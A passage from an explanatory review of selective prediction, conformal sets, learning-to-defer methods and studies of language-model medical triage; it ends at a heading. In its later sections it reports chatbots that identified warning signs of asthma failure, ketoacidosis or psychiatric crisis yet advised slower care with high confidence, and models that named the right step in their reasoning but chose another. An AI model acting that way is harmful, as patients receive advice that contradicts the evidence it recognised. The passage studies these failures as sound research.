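*Conformal prediction* adapts an existing model to give a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that on average at least a chosen share of the sets, say 90%, contain the right label. Researchers also call this share coverage, but the term used here is *set coverage*, to distinguish it from the share of cases a model decides for itself.

The method needs labelled cases that were not used in training. For each one, the developer computes a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. The developer then finds the cutoff that about 90% of these scores fall within. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is within the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, as long as the new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

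The guarantee is an average over all cases, and rare cases hardly affect it. The clinic receives 199 routine messages for every critical one. If the sets contain the right label for 90.5% of routine messages, the clinic meets its 90% target even if the sets for all 50 critical messages leave out "critical".

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the effect on datasets used to screen potential drugs. With a target of 90%, they found this:

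| Dataset | Share of the rarer class | Its set coverage, one cutoff | Its set coverage, a cutoff per class | Average set size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23, 1.23 |
| Reaching the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05, 1.26 |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12, 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99, 1.75 |

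The percentages in the last row are rough because each test split has about 28 toxic compounds. The trend is still clear. Even the rarest class here is 16 times as common as a critical message in the clinic.

A separate cutoff for each class fixes the average within each class, but it can make the method abstain often. These datasets have only two labels, so a set containing both amounts to an abstention. An average set size of 1.75 means that the method abstained on at least three-quarters of the compounds. A clinic with the same result would send most of its inbox to the nurses.

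The fix also needs labelled examples of the rare class. According to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), a class needs about 1/α − 1 of them, where α is the permitted error rate; with fewer, the method puts every label in every set. For 99% set coverage of critical messages, the clinic would need 99 known critical messages. It receives that many in two weeks but won't recognise them all, so collecting them would take longer. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes that a guarantee covers only the population that the labelled data came from, which under-represents the rare classes people care about.

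Even a guarantee for critical messages as a class is an average. At 90%, it allows five misses among the clinic's 50, and those could be the five bland messages that cost 5,000 each. A better algorithm cannot remove the problem entirely, because, as Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible with finite data and no assumptions about its distribution.

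Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found the same pattern in photographs of skin lesions. Set coverage was above target for ordinary moles and below target for melanomas, although overall coverage was on target. In a second experiment on tissue slides, the guarantee failed when the slides came from different hospitals and also when the researchers changed the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored it.

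They also warn against automating every case whose set contains a single label. A method can meet a 90% target by giving both labels for 90% of cases and a single wrong label for the other 10%, so the clinic would automate only the cases that the method got wrong. They recommend instead a procedure that directly bounds the error rate among accepted predictions. That is the right guarantee for selective prediction, but it too counts all errors equally, so even the sorter that labels every message routine could satisfy it.

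### Language models and unequal costs

Capable language models can take account of how bad each kind of error is when someone tells them. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient in a written scenario needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. They then worked out the ratio between the harm of a missed emergency and the harm of a needless referral that best explained each model's behaviour. At a ratio of ten to one, for example, a model should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 11 chance of needing emergency care. When the prompt gave no ratio, the implied ratio varied widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model.

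When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as serious, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. That figure is uncertain because the main test had only 64 emergencies, apparently four scenarios in 16 versions each. On a broader set with 640 emergencies, the gain was about 30%, with slightly more needless referrals. The models ranked patients well, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The researchers therefore suggest that a hospital choose its threshold by testing the model on cases its own clinicians have reviewed, rather than use the formula's threshold of 1 in 11. This should work as long as the ranking stays good and the patients stay similar.

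Smaller models, which a clinic might run on its own computers to protect patients' data, are less dependable. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on yes-or-no decisions with stated costs. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Adding costs to the prompt also changed their probabilities, though the evidence was the same. The researchers then removed a required cost from some items, and the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, on only 11–43% of items. Fine-tuning raised this to at least 85%. For five of the six models, the most accurate arrangement used one fine-tuned model to check whether the costs were complete and another to decide.

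A clinic can put one cost ratio in a prompt, but it can't state the cost of each message, so the model has to judge that for itself. UtilityBench tests this with 15,000 questions, each with its own cost for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L*, and a needless refusal loses 2. Answering is therefore worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and a model should answer when

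*p* ≥ (*L* − 2)/(1 + *L*).

For a question with *L* = 5 the threshold is 50%, and with *L* = 500 it is 99.4%.

More capable models didn't reliably score better. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall utility was slightly lower. With extended reasoning turned on, four models similarly solved more questions but also answered more that they should have declined. Half of the questions should be declined, often because information is missing or a premise is false, so caution helps more on this benchmark than it would in most inboxes.

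Lei and colleagues also told four models to weigh the risk of each question before answering. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved a great deal, more than it did with a simple hint about refusing, while Qwen3.7 Plus hardly changed. The benchmark's ratings of how bad a mistake on each question would be came from language models that compared questions four at a time, and their ranking agreed only moderately well with that of 25 human annotators (a correlation of 0.71). Models may be better at picking the worst of several mistakes than at judging how bad a single one would be, which is what a sorter that reads messages one at a time has to do.

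## Learning to defer and the choice of who handles a case

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention, as if the next handler were equally good at all cases. The clinic's nurses are better at some cases than others. They probably do better than the sorter on messages about symptoms, and perhaps worse on questions about which form an insurer requires. In *learning to defer*, a system estimates how well the next handler would do on each case, and passes the case on only if that handler's expected loss is lower than the model's.

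*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea with an example about skin cancer. Suppose a detector is unreliable on melanomas that lack pigment. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, those cases go to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the detector's answer. Madras and colleagues proved that abstention is the special case of deferral in which the next decision-maker has the same loss on every case. They tested deferral on partly simulated data because records of real decisions were hard to get. Deferral made the whole system more accurate or fairer, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent.

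### The loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the loss a general form that later papers build on. A predictor *h* gives case *x* a label. A deferral function *r* equals 1 if the system passes the case to an expert and 0 if it doesn't. If the true label is *y* and the expert would choose *m*, the expected loss is

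*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ *ℓ*(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + *ℓ*ₑ(*x*, *y*, *m*) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ].

Here *ℓ* is the loss from the model's label, and *ℓ*ₑ is the loss from the expert's label and can include the price of the expert's time. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the loss from the label that is used.

The best policy is to defer whenever the expert's expected loss on *x* is lower than the lowest the model could achieve. If every error costs 1 and review is free, the system should defer when

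P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ max over *y* of P(*y* | *x*),

where the right-hand side is the chance that the model's best guess is correct. An expert can beat even a perfect model of *x* by knowing things that *x* leaves out. A nurse, for instance, can open the patient's record or phone the patient.

Two messages might differ only in the loss an error would cause. On each, the sorter errs 10% of the time and a nurse 4%, and a review adds a loss of 5 units.

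| | An error costs 20 | An error costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the sorter decides | 2 | 200 |
| Expected loss if a nurse decides | 0.8 | 80 |
| Saved by deferring | 1.2 | 120 |
| Cost of review | 5 | 5 |
| Worth deferring? | No | Yes |

Deferral is worthwhile when an error costs more than 5/0.06, or about 83 units. A system trained only to reduce the number of errors treats the two messages alike because their error rates are the same. If review is free, it defers both. If the designer sets a flat cost for review, the system either defers both or keeps both, depending on that cost.

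Stakes multiply the difference in error rates between two handlers, whichever errs less, so high stakes don't always make the nurse the better choice. If nurses erred 12% of the time on the second message, deferring it would add 40 units of expected harm on top of the review cost.

An error count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose the sorter's 10% are all needless escalations, each with a loss of 5 units, and the nurse's 4% are all missed emergencies, each with a loss of 500. A system that minimises errors would choose the nurse, even though the expected loss per case is 20 with the nurse and 0.5 with the sorter, before adding the cost of the review.

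### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss rarely provides such a direction, because it changes only when a decision flips, and a small change to the parameters usually flips none. When a decision does flip, the loss jumps. Developers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function chosen so that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the deferral loss.

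Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. The clinic's model would divide its probability between "routine", "critical" and "defer". If *q* stands for these probabilities, the loss on a training message is

−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer).

The first part rewards the correct label. The second rewards deferral, but only on messages that the nurse labelled correctly. Suppose that, for one kind of message, the model's best guess is right 90% of the time and the nurse is right 96% of the time. The loss is smallest when *q* is 0.90/1.96 = 0.46 for the best guess, 0.05 for the other label and 0.96/1.96 = 0.49 for "defer". The system picks the option with the largest *q*, so it defers, as the optimal rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the system's choice always matches the optimal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model, a property called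 *consistency*.

A simpler method would train the classifier first, estimate the nurse's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple for the task. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is always right on the larger one, and the classifier can draw only a straight line. Training the classifier alone on both groups produces a line that fits neither. When it is trained together with the deferral function, it leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the smaller one. However, joint training does little to improve the model's accuracy on the messages it hands over, so it would be a poor substitute when a clinic has no nurses available.

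### Several handlers, some of them rarely needed

Many organisations use a model they bought and can't retrain. In the *two-stage* version of deferral, the handlers stay as they are and the developer trains only the router that chooses among them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed surrogates with stronger guarantees for several experts, both for this version and for joint training. The loss on a case is the cost of whichever handler the router picks, and a common choice for handler *k* is

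*c*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = 1{handler *k* is wrong} + *β*ₖ,

where *β*ₖ is the price of using that handler. The theory allows the cost to differ from case to case, but this choice makes every error equally bad.

A router can also learn to underuse a handler that is rarely the best choice. In the clinic, for example, scheduling software may be the right handler for most messages and an on-call clinician for only one in 200. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving each handler its own margin in training. Its method outperformed the standard one on four image datasets and on a task that assigned exam questions to language models of different sizes. In the exam task, however, the standard router overused the expensive general model and underused the small, cheap ones. Correcting for underused handlers is therefore different from correcting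 for neglected critical cases, and depending on the mix of handlers, it could send more work to the cheap ones.

Adding experts can also distort training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines the extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss that rewards every correct expert separately. If six of eight experts label a case correctly, that case has seven times as much influence on the model as it would in ordinary training, and such cases tend to be easy. A proposed fix rewards only one expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so the model may stop choosing a rare specialist altogether. Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate output that estimates whether that expert would be right. In their comparison, only this design stayed stable as the number of experts grew,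 kept the rare specialists and beat a standalone classifier on all three real datasets.

### Costs that somebody has to supply

The standard setting makes four assumptions, all of which are problematic when the stakes are unknown. It assumes that the designer knows the costs during training, that the system assigns each case once, at intake, that the expert is available and doesn't change, and that the training data include both handlers' results on the same cases.

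Mozannar and Sontag's theory also covers unequal costs. Their more general surrogate, which is also consistent, weights each option in proportion to how far its cost falls below the highest cost among the options. But the developer has to supply the cost of every option on every training case. If the clinic's records put every error at 20 units because nobody learned of the harm, the system will keep even messages that plainly describe an emergency. Even correct costs don't help much if the text doesn't show which messages carry them, as with the password resets.

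*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) scores classifiers using *instance-level* costs, meaning that the cost of a mistake differs from one example to the next. It doesn't deal with deferral. Across image, text and tabular data, the cost-weighted error was significantly lower than the ordinary error rate, so the classifiers' mistakes were mostly on low-cost examples. Some of these costs are based on disagreement over an example, which makes sense for grading a classifier because a mistake on a disputed example is weak evidence against the classifier. Disagreement would be a bad measure of harm in triage, where clinicians may disagree about a message because the patient might be seriously ill.

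The paper also gives a reason why costs may have little effect on training. Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that when a large neural network can separate the classes completely, the effect of giving some examples more weight fades as training continues. A clinic that knew its costs might do better to apply them after training, when setting the threshold, as Elkan's rule does, but this works only if the model's probabilities are accurate enough.

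### Labels for both handlers

Learning when a nurse would do better than the model requires data on what both would have done with the same message. Having nurses label thousands of old messages to get this data uses up the time that deferral was supposed to save, and the labeling work multiplies when there are several experts.

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, train a router while consulting at most one expert per example. For each example, the algorithm picks an expert at random and consults it with a probability that depends on how much the routers still under consideration disagree about the choice. It gives unlikely consultations more weight to keep the estimates unbiased. On ten public datasets, this matched the standard method's accuracy with roughly 35–40% as many consultations on two-class problems and less than 30% as many on the others.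 The experts were simulated, each always right about one class and guessing at random on the rest.

DeSalvo and colleagues call each consultation a "cost query", but in their experiments it reveals only whether the expert was right. The method also assumes the true label is known from the start. A clinic often lacks that label for messages it treated as routine (a problem for audits too), and it rarely knows how much harm a mistake on them caused. Reducing consultations could even be harmful here, because if all the remaining routers treat a bland message the same way, the algorithm will seldom consult anyone about it, however serious an error might be.

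### Experts who tire and queues that grow

Experts' performance varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues make the deferral rule depend on time, so that the system compares the model with the expert as they are now. One version has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert got recent ones right. The results for the recurrent version were:

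| Task | Standard deferral | With drift modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, three annotators (accuracy) | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients (AUROC) | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients (AUROC) | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, three drift patterns (accuracy) | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

AUROC is the chance that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The experts in the table are simulated, and for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the drift to tell the methods apart. On the everyday images they also replayed the annotators' real answers and found similar gains, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all information about the expert's recent performance lowered the result by at most 0.36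 percentage points.

All of this counts every error equally. The fall in specificity in the mammogram figures means more false alarms, but not necessarily more missed cancers. A system that counts both errors equally would therefore start taking cases away from the tired radiologist even if that radiologist still missed fewer cancers than the model.

Even an alert expert may have a backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a query or sends it to a queue for experts. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each query in the queue. The best policy defers a query when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for review plus the penalty for the extra waiting that the query causes. The policy defers less as the queue grows.

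The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and the system can measure it only on deferred queries that an expert has reviewed. A few lucky answers can make the model look reliable at some level of confidence, so a naive learner stops deferring queries at that level and never gets the reviews that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviews come in.

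The algorithm was tested on maths problems and medical exam questions, with confidence measured by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On the medical questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 agreed. A simple policy that trusted the agreement had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best version of the new algorithm. On the maths problems, where agreement was more informative, the simple policy was competitive.

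Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right and that the costs are known and equal for every query. Their rule depends on the level of confidence but not on the query or the answer. In a clinic, a long queue would therefore make the system less likely to defer any message, and the message about a possible clot would lose its review along with the refill requests if the sorter were equally confident about them. If the rule used a separate error cost for each message, it could stop deferring the refill requests first.

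### Consulting an expert without adopting the answer

In ordinary deferral, the expert who receives a case also decides it. But an expert's answer can be useful even when it is wrong in a predictable way, as with a weather model that tracks changes well but always forecasts too high. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks an expert for an answer and then corrects it. Before asking, the system chooses a function that sets the correction according to how far the expert's answer is from the system's own prediction. It learns this function from earlier answers while also learning which experts are worth consulting.

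On one synthetic data stream and three based on weather records, the total of squared error and fees was 1.7–7.3% lower than with the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. As the fee on one weather stream rose to 50 times its base level, the share of rounds in which the system consulted an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%. The correction seems to account for most of the gain, because a simpler way of choosing experts did equally well on three of the four streams when it used the same correction.

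A clinic might use this to correct a nurse who tends to rate messages one step too urgent, but if the messages look alike, the correction would also lower a rating that was right. The system learns how large its errors are likely to be in a given context, which a count of errors would not show. It can learn this because the true outcome arrives after every round, whether or not it consulted anyone, and because asking doesn't change the outcome. Both conditions hold when predicting tomorrow's temperature, but they may fail in a clinic, where a nurse's review can change what happens to the patient and nobody may ever hear what happened after a message went unreviewed.

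### Deferring after intake

A system that decides only at intake can't respond to a case that changes later. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, let the system choose again at every step of a patient's treatment. It compares deferring now with waiting one more step, and counts the effects of both on everything that follows, including later deferrals. The rule is to defer when

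P(*V*(model now) < *V*(expert now) − *c*) > *τ*,

where *V* is the expected total reward over the rest of the treatment, *c* is the cost of deferral and *τ* is a safety threshold. The probability reflects uncertainty about how the patient's condition will develop.

The sequential method can defer before anything has visibly gone wrong. In a synthetic test, patients moved through eight states over 15 steps. One state carried a penalty of 5 points and the others earned 1 point each. The model made its bad decisions in earlier states, where the rewards still looked fine. The sequential method deferred in those states, while a version based only on the next reward did not defer until the patient had reached the bad state.

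The researchers compared total rewards on this test, a diabetes simulator and two questions about HIV drugs, using patient records:

| Setting | Model alone | Expert alone | Mozannar and Sontag's method at each step | Sequential deferral | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | −15.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, switching to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 34% |
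| HIV, a different viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 46% |

Sequential deferral scored higher than the expert in every setting, though on second-line HIV drugs the difference was within the margin of error. Looking far ahead mattered least for diabetes, because the effects of insulin appear quickly. The version that considered only the next reward scored 36.8 there. No patient's treatment depended on the system, since the "clinician" in the diabetes test was itself a learned policy and the HIV scores are estimates from past records.

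Handing over late can create its own problems. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) examined AI agents that switch to another model partway through a task. Escalating to a stronger model gave poor value when that model received the full record of the weaker one's attempts, and shortening the record improved the result. A nurse who takes over a long conversation might face the same problem, although a patient's own words are harder to discard than an agent's failed attempts.

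Of the deferral methods here, Joshi and colleagues' method comes closest to learning stakes, because it estimates from data how much a decision now will matter later. It needs records in which somebody has already scored the outcome of each step, and the clinic has few of those for the emergencies it missed. Medical experts have to set the cost of deferral, *c*, which is a constant. Joshi and colleagues suggest a lower value in critical care than in chronic care, so the staff still have to know which kind of case they have.

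## Missed emergencies and needless escalations at intake

All of these methods need an estimate of how serious a case is, and at intake a person or program has to make that estimate from very little information. Researchers have tested how well chatbots, inbox software and nurses do this.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service inside its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes was to advise users on how urgently to follow up with a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 *vignettes*, or short invented cases, by preparing two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

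They then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend had offered false reassurance or false alarm, and whether something like insurance or transport made it hard to get care. Each detail had two options, so every vignette had 16 versions, and the test produced 960 responses.

Three physicians on the team set the correct answers by separately rating each vignette from A to D, using clinical guidelines. A meant that the patient could stay at home, B that they could wait for an appointment in the coming weeks, C that they needed a doctor within a day or two, and D that they should go straight to an emergency department. The physicians agreed closely. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. For example, they accepted both C and D for a patient whose calf had swollen after a long flight.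 ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 99.5% of its responses to vignettes rated C or D.

It did worse at both ends of the scale when only one level was correct:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B, within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C, within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D, emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

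The 52% miss rate became the headline, but it rests on two illnesses: an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood for lack of insulin. During peer review the team added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling all six illnesses would lower the miss rate to 17%. That is no better an estimate of how many emergencies the product misses, because the team didn't choose the six to match the emergencies people actually have.

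The responses are more informative than the rate. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement includes several similar responses, in which the model noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, or correctly named early ketoacidosis but cited the patient's ability to keep down sips of fluid as reassuring. The model picked out the evidence in the message but gave advice that didn't match it.

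The changes in context mattered less. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, a friend's comment raised the share of responses that changed level to 13%, from 3% without the comment. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care, which the paper's abstract reports as most of them, and nearly all the shifted answers were still acceptable. Race and sex had no clear effect, though the test was too small to rule out an important one.

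### Crisis banners

ChatGPT Health could also show a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in both versions and all 16 variations. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses.

In one scenario, a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The alert banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history. When the message also included normal blood tests, which don't make suicide any less likely, the banner never appeared. The triage advice was C every time, with or without the blood tests.

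The paper also describes the banners as inverted relative to severity, because they appeared more often for patients who had not named a method. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses when the patient had not named a method and in 16 of 96 when the patient had. The main text and the supplement differ on which scenarios named a method, but the totals are the same either way. These counts are good evidence that the banner was unreliable, but only thin evidence of a reversed pattern, because each total comes from a single scenario.

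### OpenAI's reply and the retests

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect typical use, because the product is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt required the model to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask for more information. A peer reviewer had also objected, in the published reviews, that real patients don't write such prompts. The same reviewer later added that the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the model had not really been tested 960 times.

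Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer, with these results for the four emergency vignettes:

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
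|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, no answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models, acting as judges, converted the free-text answers into letters. Every free-text miss was a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. A judge limited to one letter may well pick C for that advice, but a patient who followed it would probably be safe. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

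So the miss rate depends heavily on the format, and a figure like 52% shouldn't be applied to chatbots in general. But the format doesn't excuse ChatGPT Health's misses. It chose C from a list in which D was to go to the ER now, and no judge had to interpret its answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

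They also object to the answers counted as correct. A physician who audited their results didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. If C is right for the version without test results, 15 of the original 33 misses disappear, leaving 18 in 48 responses, or 38%. The correct answer for the version with test results is harder to dispute. That version describes low oxygen, reduced airflow and raised carbon dioxide, which according to the supplement indicate that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health answered C in 13 of 16 responses to it.

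In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the original benchmark on OpenEvidence, a product for physicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and over-triaged 68% of the cases that could stay at home. It missed a quarter of the emergencies when test results were left out and none when they were included. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, accuracy was also higher with objective findings (85%) than without (73%). They point out that a patient who knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading to hand, so a single question could supply the missing evidence.

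The results were different again in psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by one level. Of their 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, and all of them ranked the cases in a similar order. They differed mostly in where they set the thresholds between levels, which a developer can adjust afterwards. A relabelling rule fitted to each chatbot raised accuracy on newly worded messages about the same cases without causing any more missed emergencies. Whether this would work on new cases is unknown.

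OpenAI has since changed the product. The January test used a version built on gpt-5-mini. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, reports that the newer GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering the health feature to American adults on 23 July. A lawsuit filed the day before sought to have a California court block the feature until independent auditors could verify its safety. Users can link their medical records, which might supply some of the evidence missing from the symptom-only vignettes.

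Vignettes can't show how many emergencies people bring to a chatbot, what symptoms they would leave out, or whether they follow its advice. In the psychiatric test, a typical message ran to 564 words and contained every fact needed to judge its urgency, whereas the clinic's patient with the sore calf wrote a line or two and wanted a new appointment. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that clean information makes their test conservative, since real patients under-report symptoms. They may be right, but a chatbot can also question a real patient, so it isn't clear in which direction the test errs. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test and thinks human clinicians still have the advantage there. Tests that use single messages also miss conversations that turn dangerous later.

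### Recognising a danger without acting on it

The pattern in the asthma responses also appeared in other products. Weilnhammer and colleagues read the explanations behind the 23 missed psychiatric emergencies. The chatbots had often identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but justified a slower response by citing the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence. All 23 answers had high confidence ratings, so a router that escalated only low-confidence answers would not have escalated any of them.

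*Large language models for late-life depression*, a test of three chatbots, also found a gap between recognising warning signs and responding to them. ChatGPT recognised all of the warning signs in 48 of 60 responses but gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30. The two figures cover different sets of responses, so the difference between them does not precisely measure the gap.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but chose something else in 3.1–9.1% of cancer care items. The model with the lowest rate committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one, so a low rate does not by itself show good judgement.

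*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, scored a randomly chosen hazardous message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time.

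That probably overstates how well the model represented hazards. Physicians wrote half of the messages, and 66% of those were hazards, compared with 6% of the half that came from real patients. A probe that could only tell physician-written messages from real ones would already score about 83% on the same measure. Still, the gap between 83% and 98% suggests that the model represented some of the hazards that its answers missed.

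Correcting the answers by intervening inside the model proved difficult. The best of the four methods fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. For triage, it may be easier to leave the model's answer unchanged and use a separate detector to decide whether to escalate.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) suggests that the signal can get lost when a model chooses a lettered answer. In small open models, internal features related to medicine were active while the model read the case, whether it had to answer in prose or with a letter, but inactive when it chose a letter. The effect of answer format on accuracy varied between models, and none of this work examined the model behind ChatGPT Health.

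### Two studies of real inboxes

The Southern California Permanente Medical Group used software to sort patient messages, which clinicians then answered. The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* describes a program that labels each message by topic and flags the most serious ones, such as those about chest pain. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that the program was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for the urgency labels patients chose. Replies to high-acuity messages took about 5 hours instead of 22.

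Saving 17 hours could matter a great deal to someone with a worsening infection, though five hours is still a long time to wait with a blood clot. The comparison with patients' own labels is also useful, because asking patients to mark their messages as urgent is the simplest alternative to sorting software, and it did badly here. But a clinic can't tell from an accuracy of 81% how many urgent messages the software missed unless someone reads a sample of the unflagged ones.

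In Tang and colleagues' study of 3.6 million message threads, people sorted the messages. HealthDay's *Factors identified in disparities of response to patient messages* (2026) reports that the study included 511,020 patients. According to epocrates, nurses and medical assistants decided within seconds, with little clinical context, whether a message needed the doctor.

Punctuation and tone mattered as well as greetings and length. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that messages with several question marks or exclamation points were more likely to get a response, while those expressing frustration or sadness were slightly less likely to. A sorter who favours cheerful messages could easily overlook someone with depression.

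Medical Economics reports that, after adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 11.6% less likely in relative terms to get a reply from the clinician they wrote to. Writing style accounted for nearly half of the differences between patient groups, according to Columbia Public Health, while message content explained little.

These are associations, and some may have innocent explanations. For example, staff may forward a message that greets the doctor by name because the patient has seen that doctor for years. Still, human sorters seem to respond to features that have little to do with medical need, and software trained on their decisions would probably do the same.

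### How often emergency nurses get it wrong

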